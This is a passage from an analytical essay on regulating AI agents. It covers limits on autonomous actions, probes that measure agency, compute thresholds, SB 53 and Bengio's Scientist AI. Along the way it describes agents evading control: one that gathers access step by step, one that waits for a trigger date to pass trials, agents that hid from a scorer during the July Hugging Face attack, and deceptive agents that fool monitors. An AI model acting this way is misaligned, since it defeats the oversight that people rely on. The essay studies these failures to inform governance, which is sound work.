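2. **Many people can share the work.** Suppose each run of an agent has a 1% chance of finding a dangerous loophole. If 100 people each run it once, independently, the chance that at least one run finds the loophole is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. One person making 100 runs would have the same chance, but only that person would exceed a limit on inference per user.
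3. **A run has no clear beginning or end.** An agent can save its results on Monday and continue from them on Tuesday. Another agent might find the saved results and use them without knowing how much computation they took.
4. **Agents can learn while working.** An agent might search for hours to find a good sequence of steps, then train its own model to produce that sequence immediately. The next time, the meter would show almost no inference, though the agent could do everything it could before.

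Better engineering also makes a limit on inference compute less restrictive. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, with a million-token input, V4-Pro needs 27% as many operations per token as its predecessor. Under a fixed limit, V4-Pro could therefore write nearly four times as much.

Ord's more basic objection is that training thresholds identify dangerous models, while a limit on inference would regulate how people use a model, which is harder to check. A regulator would need records from whoever runs the model. Large cloud providers could supply some of these, and Ansari judges that 15 of 20 possible tools for governing inference already have a basis in commercial technology. But none of the 20 is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Someone using downloaded weights at home would also escape any tool that depends on a cloud provider.

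### Length of autonomous action

Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent may take in a row before a person intervenes, regardless of how its developers built it. The proposal calls a sequence of actions "acceptable" if it carries low existential risk and "strongly acceptable" if it carries very low existential risk. In its simplest form, the rule is:

If all sequences of T − 1 actions are strongly acceptable, then sequences of T actions are acceptable.

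To see why this might hold, suppose that some unknown function g gives every sequence a risk score, and that a sequence is acceptable if its score is 0 or less. Suppose also that one extra action can raise the score by at most ε. A strongly acceptable sequence is one with a safety margin of at least ε, so its score is −ε or less. Then:

g(T actions) ≤ g(T − 1 actions) + ε ≤ −ε + ε = 0

The longer sequence is acceptable, but it may leave no margin for a further increase, so the regulator can't repeat the argument to allow T + 1 actions. Agents would first have to work at length T for some time, and the regulator would raise the limit only if it found from their record that the risk at T was also very low. Compute thresholds rest on similar reasoning. If models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP have proved very safe, people are willing to accept models trained with 10²⁵.

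The argument depends on two assumptions: that no single action can cause a catastrophe when the world is in a strongly acceptable state, and that T − 1 actions always leave the world in such a state. Osogami says both assumptions need evidence because mathematics can't support them.

A developer or deployer would tell the regulator which actions the agent can take, how many it may take before a person steps in, and what evidence shows that sequences within that limit are safe. The count could include only actions with outside effects, such as payments or calls to other software, and not the tokens the agent produces while reasoning. An agent that controls machinery would have a different limit from one that drafts reports.

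Suppose an agent has completed thousands of runs of 999 actions without harm, so the regulator allows 1,000. But with each of those 999 actions, the agent has given itself a little more access to a company's systems, and the 1,000th, an ordinary login, gives it control of all of them. The first assumption could still be true, because a login from a normal state is harmless. The second is false, because the earlier actions have left the world in a dangerous state that nobody noticed. Osogami proposed counting actions because the state of the world is hard to observe, but that also makes it hard for a regulator to check the second assumption.

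Strictly limiting the number of actions could still stop this agent. If it had to stop after 100 and kept no access or memory afterwards, it would never finish a plan that takes 1,000. This protection depends on keeping the limit low, so raising it because the agent has a clean record would remove the protection. It also depends on what resets the count. If a person just clicks "continue" after every 100 actions, the agent can still take all 1,000. Osogami also mentions the possibility of an agent that waits for a particular date, which could pass every trial before then, however long the trial.

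A clean record is also weak evidence about extremely rare disasters. If 3 million independent runs all end safely, statisticians can be about 95% confident that the chance of disaster is below one in a million per run. A risk just under that limit would be excellent for most products but unacceptable for human extinction, because popular agents could easily complete a million runs in a day.

**One harmful act.** A coding agent can delete a company's customer records with one command, so any limit that permits even one action would allow it. Osogami answers that developers must exclude actions that are dangerous by themselves, and that an agent isn't ready for use if its possible actions are too open-ended to check individually. This works for a travel agent with a short list of permitted bookings. But a coding agent can usually run any command, which could do anything from listing files to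 attacking a hospital. A strict reading of Osogami's condition would keep most such agents off the market.

An agent could also write a program that performs 10,000 operations and start it with one command. Whether the agent stayed within its limit would depend on whether this counted as one action or 10,000. Delegation also makes actions hard to count. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) describes how a system becomes more autonomous when one agent gives another agent work that a person used to do. Osogami would therefore count all the connected actions as one "action graph", and allow a graph of N actions once graphs of N − 1 had proved strongly acceptable. This would cover agents under a common controller, but Osogami has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance, which is roughly how the message board in July began.

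The limit can vary by action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people can't approve every step of a long task, and recommends choosing which steps need a human decision by how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. Under such a rule, a coding agent might edit files all day but have to stop before deleting a database. This rule handles a single harmful act much better than a count does. Operators can already adjust an agent's autonomy for each task and tool, according to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026). But the Singapore document also recommends relaxing approval requirements for agents that prove reliable, and an agent that starts misbehaving only late could have its requirements relaxed before then.

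### Measured agency

Two agents with the same permissions might differ greatly in how stubbornly they pursue a goal. Boddy and Joseph want to measure this directly, using three dimensions:

- **Preference rigidity:** how consistently the system keeps the same preferences and ways of deciding, whatever the task requires.
- **Independent operation:** how far it proceeds on its own assumptions without asking a person for clarification.
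- **Goal persistence:** how far it keeps pursuing a goal when it meets obstacles, changing its methods but not its aim.

They would look for these traits in the model's internal activity. At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, h. Researchers could record h while the model works through scenarios that call for more or less persistence, and train a simple formula, called a linear probe, to tell them apart:

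score = w · h + b

The probe learns the weights w and the constant b, and a high score indicates persistence. A second probe supplies a direction, v, in which to push the internal activity:

h → h + αv

If the target for persistence were −0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1 and the first probe read 0.4, a controller would adjust α until the reading fell to −0.5. The method builds on work by Chen and colleagues, who used probes to read and change a chatbot's internal picture of its user's age, gender, education and social status. Boddy and Joseph think the method would be harder to fool than a test of outputs, because a deceptive agent can control what it writes more easily than its internal activity.

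A regulator could then set different limits for different industries. An agent running critical infrastructure might have low rigidity and little independence but high persistence, so that it worked reliably and could still be corrected. For the most serious risks, Boddy and Joseph propose hard ceilings, similar to emission standards, and a ban on developing or deploying any agent that exceeds them.

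This would be the most direct of the five approaches if the measurements worked. But detecting a user's apparent age is much easier than detecting a disposition that might appear only after days of work. Lowering persistence would probably also make an agent less useful, since finishing a long task requires returning to the goal after each setback. Low rigidity causes problems too, as when employees talked Anthropic's shopkeeping agent into giving discounts. And a developer who trained a model to get low readings might teach it to represent its goals in a way the probe couldn't detect.

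The probes would also work less well on groups of agents. Some of the agents in the July attack ended their own runs to help the others, so an individual agent might have looked only moderately persistent while the group kept going for days. A ceiling on each model would have to be combined with a limit on how many could work together.

### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, propose regulating developers rather than classifying models. The law would apply to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or planned to in the current one. The figure is only an illustration. The duties could range from publishing safety information to undergoing the constant inspections that nuclear plants face. In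 between, a company might have to appoint a chief risk officer or hire independent auditors.

They argue partly that companies change more slowly than models. SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed it, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that was almost certainly trained with less compute than that but still beat many leading models at coding. A spending trigger would have covered OpenAI regardless. It would also remove the need to decide when an updated model counts as a new one, because the company would report on all its systems at regular intervals.

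They also compare AI companies to banks. A medicine rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight. Similarly, an AI company might let someone steal a valuable algorithm, or connect two models that are safe only when kept separate. The attack in July came mostly from an internal model that OpenAI was testing, so a rule that applied only to products on sale would not have covered that model. A rule for large developers could cover how they run such tests.

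A trigger based on dangerous behaviour would be more precise, but Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that it would give companies a reason not to look for that behaviour. This is a good argument against making a bad test result the only trigger. A company that the law already covers for other reasons has less to lose by testing for dangerous behaviour.

A developer might try to avoid the rules by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Banking and labour law already have ways to treat connected companies as one, and because the United States has only five to ten such developers, evasion would probably be obvious. Small companies that use powerful models are much harder to regulate. Anyone can download the weights of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and connect them to tools without spending anything close to $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer if dangerous abilities spread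 this widely, though they think the largest developers would still need rules of their own.

### One chatbot, one coding agent and one planner

Three examples show how the five lines differ. The chatbot is Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta runs without tools to answer questions. The coding agent is DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which a small company has put in a scaffold that can run commands. The planner is a hypothetical system that a large developer trains with 10²⁷ FLOP to maximise a shipping company's market share over twenty years. The entries for agency are guesses, since nobody has measured it.

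| Line | Chatbot | Coding agent | Long-term planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Above 10²⁵, below 10²⁶ | Below both, counting pre-training only | Above both |
| Inference compute | Small for each answer | Large, but depends on what counts as a run | Probably large, unless it has learned to plan in one step |
| Autonomous actions | One reply at a time | Up to thousands | No natural end |
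| Measured agency | Little independence | Independent, and persistent within a task | Probably high on all three dimensions |
| Developer's spending | Covers Meta | Misses the small company; covers DeepSeek only if it spends enough | Covers the developer |

The 10²⁵ threshold applies stricter rules to the chatbot than to the agent that can run commands, which is backwards. The 10²⁶ threshold separates the planner from the other two, but only because the example gives it so much training compute. If the developer distilled the planner into a model the size of V4.1-Flash, the smaller version might fall below the threshold and keep much of its ability. The spending rule puts the chatbot and the planner in the same group, although a regulator could still give the developer different duties for each.

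Counting autonomous actions is the most reliable way to separate the chatbot from the two agents, and whoever runs the scaffold can already do it. It is less reliable for separating the agents from each other. A limit of 5,000 actions would interrupt the planner, but also the coding agent in the middle of a large job, and there is no evidence that a limit of 5,000 is safer than one of 10,000.

Measured agency looks better suited to that task, but Boddy and Joseph define goal persistence as persistence through obstacles, not over time. A coding agent that refuses to give up on a bug could score as high as a planner that refuses to give up on a twenty-year goal. In the earlier reward example, the length of time an agent cared about made the difference, so a probe would have to detect how far ahead a goal extends, and nobody has shown that one can.

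The fourth premise is therefore true of rules for systems that act, since a regulator can count actions and require approval for irreversible ones. It isn't yet true of a ban on long-term planners, because none of the five lines reliably identifies them. The clearest sign that the shipping planner is different is that its developer rewarded it for results over twenty years. That would be in the company's training records, which a regulator with powers over large developers could demand to see. Checking the records would identify a planner that someone built on purpose, but not one whose long-term goal had emerged from training on shorter tasks.

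## Making rules early or waiting for evidence

The fifth premise in the case for separate rules is that lawmakers must write them before the dangerous systems exist. In 2023, OpenAI and Yann LeCun both considered existing AI systems fairly modest but disagreed about whether to start preparing rules for more powerful ones.

In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that AI could conceivably exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years, and that such systems would need "special treatment". They proposed an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. It would have authority over any project above some threshold of capability or computing power, and could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. Companies working well below the threshold would need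 no licences or audits. They thought existing systems carried risks similar to those of other internet technologies, and that applying similar standards to both existing and far more powerful systems would dilute the focus on the powerful ones.

LeCun told the *Financial Times* that regulating AI then would be like regulating jet airlines in the mid-1920s, about 15 years before the first jet aircraft flew, CoinGeek reported. He said that no existing system could learn as well as a cat and that language models couldn't plan or reason, according to Gizmodo's *Meta’s Chief AI Guy Says Don’t Regulate Us*. The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* reports that he also suspected the companies that wanted rules of seeking "regulatory capture", in which an industry's leaders shape regulation to keep out competitors.

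The comparison with aviation helps LeCun less than he intended. In 1926, before jets existed, the United States passed the Air Commerce Act, and the federal government began licensing pilots and certifying aircraft. Nobody could have written sensible rules for jet engines then, but when jets arrived, officials already had the authority to inspect them and decades of experience with other aircraft. OpenAI was mostly asking for an institution of this kind, which could exist before anyone knew how a superintelligence would work. It would still need a threshold, which OpenAI didn't specify.

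### What LeCun holds now

Agents are now on sale, so LeCun can no longer argue that there is nothing to regulate. In an April 2026 talk at Brown University, he said that almost none of them could predict the outcome of their actions and that acting without such predictions "might be dangerous" (Brown University, 2026). But he told Forlini (2026) that he had "zero concerns" about incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face. He called them "totally preventable", saying that the agents had done what their developers asked and that the isolated environments meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed".

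LeCun still opposes slowing AI development. Park Ji-eun (2026), in the South Korean outlet iNews24, quotes him as saying in October that developing AI under proper safety standards would be safer than building jets. He added that AI improves gradually and in many separate fields, so a system with superhuman powers couldn't suddenly appear and take over. *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026) transcribes a United Nations speech in which LeCun said that human-level AI would take much longer than two or three years. He also compared restricting access to AI with restricting the printing press in the 15th century. In June, when the United States was blocking foreigners from using some of Anthropic's models, he summed up his view: "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no" (TechCentral.ie, *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*, 2026).

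That leaves room for quite a lot of regulation. If better containment would have prevented the July attack, a rule requiring it seems to impose little burden, and people can support it without believing in superintelligence. LeCun's argument from gradual progress is weaker, because a gradual gain in ability can still produce a sudden change in behaviour, as in the earlier example of seizing control. He also makes an exception for mathematics and programming, where he says AI can invent new things, and AI research relies heavily on both.

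### Harms that already exist

Some critics think the debate about future systems is a distraction. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking AI developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published a reply within days. Their 2021 paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, had argued that language models string together plausible text without reference to its meaning.

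They replied that the letter dwelt on imagined "digital minds" while companies were already exploiting workers, taking people's data, flooding the internet with synthetic media and concentrating power in a few hands. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and model designs, make synthetic media recognisable as such, and take responsibility for what their products generate. Like Timaite and Castelle, they worried that talk of autonomous machines draws attention away from the people who build and sell them.

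In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024, Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and many co-authors argue that addressing present and future harms is "not a question of either/or", because the two often share mechanisms and solutions. California offers some support for this. In the weeks before Governor Gavin Newsom decided on a bill about catastrophic risks in 2024, he signed more than a dozen others about known risks of AI, including deepfakes. One state in one year is thin evidence, but legislators there evidently had time to address both kinds of risk.

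The critique weakens the case for separate treatment more than the case for early rules in general. OpenAI's 2023 statement used the danger of future systems as a reason to leave present ones mostly alone, including all the products OpenAI was selling at the time. A disclosure rule like the one the four critics wanted would avoid this problem, and it could also cover the training records that would reveal a deliberately built long-term planner.

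Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, question whether future systems need special rules. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will transform society over decades, much as electricity did. Organisations have to change how they work before they gain much from a new technology, and they are slow to adopt it where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power. People decide what to connect a system to, so a very capable one may control very little.

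They therefore recommend resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, whatever the cause. Examples include better defences against hacking, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and research that reduces uncertainty about the risks. They oppose "nonproliferation" policies, such as licensing developers or restricting who may have powerful models. They argue that these would leave AI in the hands of a few companies, and that a society relying on them would be fragile, since a single theft or leak could defeat the restriction. They also distrust any argument that multiplies the size of a catastrophe by a guess at its probability, and prefer policies that would be worth having even if the catastrophe was never going to happen.

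The July attack fits part of this account, because poor isolation and excessive access are ordinary security failures. But slow adoption gave no protection, because OpenAI was only running a test and Hugging Face didn't have to adopt the agents to be attacked by them. Hospitals and banks may well take decades to reorganise around AI, but that delay gives much less protection against dangers that arise inside the companies developing it.

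### What each mistake would cost

A rule made too early can target the wrong thing, as fixed compute thresholds already do in some cases. It can also delay useful products and help large companies by imposing costs that small ones can't afford. These harms grow as rules get stricter. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes halting dangerous advances in AI while preserving access to present applications, and *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) also calls for governments to agree on a prohibition. If they are wrong about the danger, a ban would deprive the world of whatever the next generations of AI could safely have contributed to medicine and science.

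If a rule comes too late, people suffer harm that it would have prevented. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues argue that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too soon. Whether they are right depends a great deal on whether people can undo the harm.

An example with made-up numbers shows why. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a new kind of agent is dangerous. A rule that prevents the danger costs 10 a year in lost benefits. Without the rule, a dangerous agent causes losses of 100 a year. After one year, everyone learns whether the agent is dangerous, and the government can then introduce or repeal the rule. These are the expected costs over 50 years:

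| Policy | If people can undo the harm | If nobody can undo the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Make the rule now, and repeal it if the agent is safe | 34.5 | 34.5 |
| Wait a year, and make the rule if the agent is dangerous | 29.5 | 250 |
| Make a permanent rule now | 500 | 500 |

The early rule costs 10 in the first year and has a 5% chance of costing 10 a year for the next 49 years. Waiting replaces the first-year cost with a 5% chance of losing 100, so its expected cost is slightly lower if the harm stops when the rule begins. If the harm is irreversible, waiting carries a 5% chance of losing 100 a year for 50 years.

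Waiting is therefore the better policy for most ordinary product risks, but a poor one for a permanent loss of control. A permanent rule is worse than waiting even when the harm is irreversible, because in this example it would probably impose 50 years of costs without preventing any harm. With irreversible harm, the repealable rule is worth making if the chance of danger is above about 0.2%, and the permanent rule only if it is above 10%. People who disagree about whether the chance is 1% or 10% could still agree on a rule that a government would reliably repeal, even though Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can estimate such a probability precisely.

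Real governments don't reliably repeal rules, particularly once some companies benefit from them. The example also assumes that harmless evidence arrives after a year, but a system that recognises tests may provide none, in which case waiting doesn't help anyone decide. Some early decisions are also hard to reverse. For instance, once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall all the copies.

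### Rules that wait for a trigger

Governments can also write a rule early and have it take effect only if AI reaches a stated level. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues consider this the key to governing AI while people disagree about how fast it will advance. Under their proposal, strict requirements would begin automatically when AI reached certain milestones, and would relax if progress slowed. The requirements for systems that might circumvent human control could include licences, limits on their autonomy in important social roles, and a halt to development until protections were ready. An earlier version of their paper, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (October 2023), proposed licences and pauses, but not automatic triggers.

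People can support such a law whether they expect dangerous agents in two years or in forty. If LeCun is right about timing, the strict requirements will not take effect for a long time and will impose very little burden. The law would also spare legislators from negotiating during an emergency, when the companies they want to restrain might be richer and more useful than they are now.

But somebody has to notice when AI reaches the milestone. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues admit that tests can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous capability but can't reliably rule one out, so they want large safety margins and want developers to prove that a system is safe. They add that this is easier to prove for systems that can't do much.

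Until such laws exist, they ask companies to make conditional commitments, which are promises to take stated precautions if a stated capability appears. In an example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a developer would strengthen security, restrict the model's use and monitor it in real time if the model could meaningfully help novices make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

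At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a system if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. By late 2025, eight of the twenty companies that signed had not published the safety frameworks they had promised, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

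The published frameworks differ in what they cover. Amazon promises not to deploy a model publicly without suitable safeguards if the model crosses a critical threshold, for example in hacking or automated AI research. That promise doesn't cover models the company is still testing.

### A threshold met by forecast

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The concern is that a company could develop much more dangerous systems before its own staff, let alone a government, had prepared for them. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes the two ways to meet it. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling in the pace at which AI capabilities improve:

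(progress per year now) / (progress per year at baseline) ≥ 2

Automated research, rather than extra staff or chips, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The threshold applies if Anthropic observes or expects this doubling.

In August 2026, Anthropic publicly reported that the acceleration was less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the same report was less confident. Its central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR read the private version and calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November,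 METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. It still found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, though most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

METR also published a broader study that day, after eleven weeks of work at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises its figures. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Benchmark scores alone gave a factor of 1.9, other ways of analysing them gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. If progress was twice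 as fast overall, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Five days later, Anthropic announced in a filing for its share offering that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected of future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Its system card for Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, says the company didn't think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are consistent because the card covers one model and the filing covers the direction of the company's research.

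Anthropic had a good reason to use a forecast, because an acceleration shows up in benchmarks only after the research behind it is finished. On 2 November, the company had admitted that it once failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A rule that required Anthropic to observe an acceleration first would probably have taken effect late, even if the company followed it carefully.

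The disadvantage is that outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's evaluators found most informative. The redacted material included forecasts for future models. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show competitors how to go faster. The filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. In May, METR (2026) had also judged that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research.

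Meeting the threshold has fairly mild consequences. Anthropic plans to record critical development activity and have AI search the records for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and more systematic tests of its models' alignment. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but says it can't commit to following them on its own. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) likewise concludes from the first version of the filing that Anthropic won't slow down unless its competitors do.

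This probably made it easier for Anthropic to announce early that it had met the threshold. If the announcement had required it to stop training models while it was preparing to sell shares, the company would have had a strong incentive to forecast slower progress. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues want triggers with much more serious consequences, so someone other than the developer would need to decide when AI had reached them, and would need access to the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

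OpenAI has added checks that depend on how a model is used instead of on a forecast. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes reviews before a model moves from research to use by the company's staff, and again before release. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases. The reviews are a clear improvement on promises that cover only public release, and it is much easier to establish that staff have started using a model than that progress has doubled. But a review before staff use could have come too late to prevent the July attack, which began during an evaluation.

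### California's two attempts

The dispute about timing was most concrete in California, where State Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and the ability to shut the model down completely. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Developers would also have had to report incidents that increased this risk, including a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested.

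Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it didn't account for how people would use a model, so a large model doing something trivial would have faced strict standards while a small one making critical decisions would have faced none. Newsom agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on evidence of what AI systems could do and where they were heading.

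His objection about size has held up well, since DeepSeek and others have built strong agents with far less training compute than the bill's threshold. But it is a weaker argument for having no law, because the bill would have let a state agency revise the threshold from 2027, and a regulator could have written separate rules for smaller models used in risky settings.

Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommended transparency, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, adopted much of this, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

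SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training. Its main duties fall on developers above that threshold with annual revenue of more than $500 million:

- **A published framework.** The developer must explain how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and must follow its own framework. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change.
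- **A report on each new model.** This includes a summary of the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks and of any involvement by outside evaluators.
- **Summaries of risk from internal use.** The developer normally sends these to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months.
- **Incident reports.** The developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

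The law also protects whistleblowers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Unlike SB 1047, it doesn't require a shutdown capability or prohibit the release of an unreasonably dangerous model. It mostly turns the voluntary frameworks into promises the state can enforce. A developer can still write an undemanding framework, but the public and its competitors will be able to see that it is undemanding.

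SB 53 treats evading control as a risk of any frontier model and doesn't create a category for agents. A risk is "catastrophic" if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The law includes a model evading the control of its developer or user among the possible causes. A developer's framework must also cover the risk that a model circumvents oversight during internal use.

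The reporting rules are narrower. A developer must report a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. It must also report a model that uses deception to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

A lawyer could reasonably argue either way about whether these provisions required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. There were no reported injuries, and it isn't obvious that the automatic scorer, which the agents were mainly hiding from, counts as one of the developer's controls. But the exception for tests probably wouldn't apply, because the evaluation was designed to measure hacking, not deception. If the law is meant to collect evidence before a disaster, it should clearly cover a case like this.

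Nearly two years passed between the introduction of SB 1047 and the day SB 53 took effect, 1 January 2026. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow about 80-fold in that time. This is a strong argument for setting up reporting, inspection and triggers before anyone can prove they are necessary, especially since these measures would do relatively little harm if the danger never appeared. The fifth premise is a much weaker argument for a permanent ban. Cohen and colleagues' proposal lies between the two, because they would lift their ban once developers could show a design was safe. How much harm the ban would do therefore depends on whether anyone can find such a design.

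## Building capable systems that are not agents

Cohen and colleagues would lift their ban for any design that developers could show to be safe. Yoshua Bengio's candidate for such a design is a system that isn't an agent. He, Cohen and others proposed it under the name "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* in February 2025. That June, Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build it. The physicist Aguirre (2025) argues in *Keep the Future Human* that governments should block one dangerous combination of abilities and let developers build almost everything else.

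### How Scientist AI would work

The 2025 design has two parts. A world model generates theories that explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. The system doesn't settle on one theory. It weights each by how probable it is, given the data, and averages their answers:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(theory | data) · P(answer | question, theory)

Suppose an AI agent running a chemical plant proposes to open a valve. One theory, with a probability of 90%, gives a 0.1% chance of an explosion. Another, with a probability of 10%, gives a 50% chance. The weighted average is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 5%. A system that used only the most probable theory would report 0.1%, which might lead to an explosion. Cohen's cautious agent, which assumes the worst plausible theory, would use 50%.

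LawZero published a more detailed design in July 2026. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into three stages.

The first stage rewrites the training data. An ordinary language model trained on the sentence "I agree with you" learns to produce it. But a person in a job interview might say this only to get the job, as Bengio (2025) pointed out in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*. Scientist AI would receive a record that the person said they agreed, which is true whatever they privately thought. It would have to estimate the probability of the separate statement that they really agreed. Only things like direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations would enter the data as facts. Bengio compares today's models to actors, who imitate or please people, and Scientist AI to a psychologist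 who tries to explain them.

In the second stage, developers train a "Predictor" to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. It can answer immediately or use an "Explainer", which proposes intermediate statements for the Predictor to assess. For a mathematical conjecture, the Explainer might propose a proof sketch, which a person can also read. The Predictor's confidence in the conjecture would then depend partly on its confidence in the sketch.

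The third stage is a scaffold that decides whether to release an answer. It has the Predictor estimate the probability of a particular harm if the scaffold releases the answer (p) and if it doesn't (p₀). It withholds the answer if:

log(p / (1 − p)) − log(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) > α

People choose the threshold α. The formula compares odds, so a rise in the chance of a disaster from one in a billion to one in a million counts as about ten times as large as a rise from 1% to 2%.

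The same calculation can check the actions that other systems propose, which is its most important use for governing agents. A company would send each action its agent proposes to the Predictor and block those that are too likely to cause harm. Bengio argues that today's monitors are too weak to keep up with very powerful agents, but that a state-of-the-art agent used as a monitor might itself deceive people. Predicting whether an action will hurt someone requires a good understanding of the world, but not a goal.

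### Why training might not produce hidden goals

A predictor could still pick up a goal by accident, as the video-game agent did when it learned to ignore the coin. LawZero's main protection against this is "consequence invariance", which means that developers train the Predictor on a fixed set of data and never reward it for what happens after people use its answers. In the earlier chess example, this corresponds to training a system to grade moves rather than training it on the results of games.

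Under the rule, developers may not even compare several trained versions in use and keep the one whose predictions turned out best. They may record later events as ordinary observations, but only for a future training run. Commercial developers would find this ban hard to accept, since keeping the version that customers like best is a normal way to improve a product.

Bengio and colleagues then prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

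P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

All the Predictors that random initial settings could give are sorted into bands by how far their answers are from the best ones the data support, and R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band. C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a billion. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

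They expect R to be tiny because the harms they have in mind would require the Predictor to misjudge many safety questions in a coordinated way. If a plan needed 20 wrong judgments and each had an independent 10% chance, the chance of all 20 would be 10⁻²⁰. But errors can have a common cause. For example, one clue could reveal twenty safety tests. They reply that coordinated patterns remain rare among equally accurate Predictors, and that training doesn't directly favour them. This is plausible for deliberate deception, but researchers still have to test whether it holds for enormous neural networks.

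The proof also measures danger against the best conclusion from the data, which may be wrong. If the data wrongly suggested that a chemical was harmless, a perfectly trained Predictor would approve every plan that released it, and the theorem would not rule this out. The theorem also does not cover misuse, malicious inputs or groups of interacting Predictors. Finally, the whole design depends on separating facts from claims in a vast amount of human text, but the paper only lists requirements for rewriting the data and has no finished algorithm for doing so.

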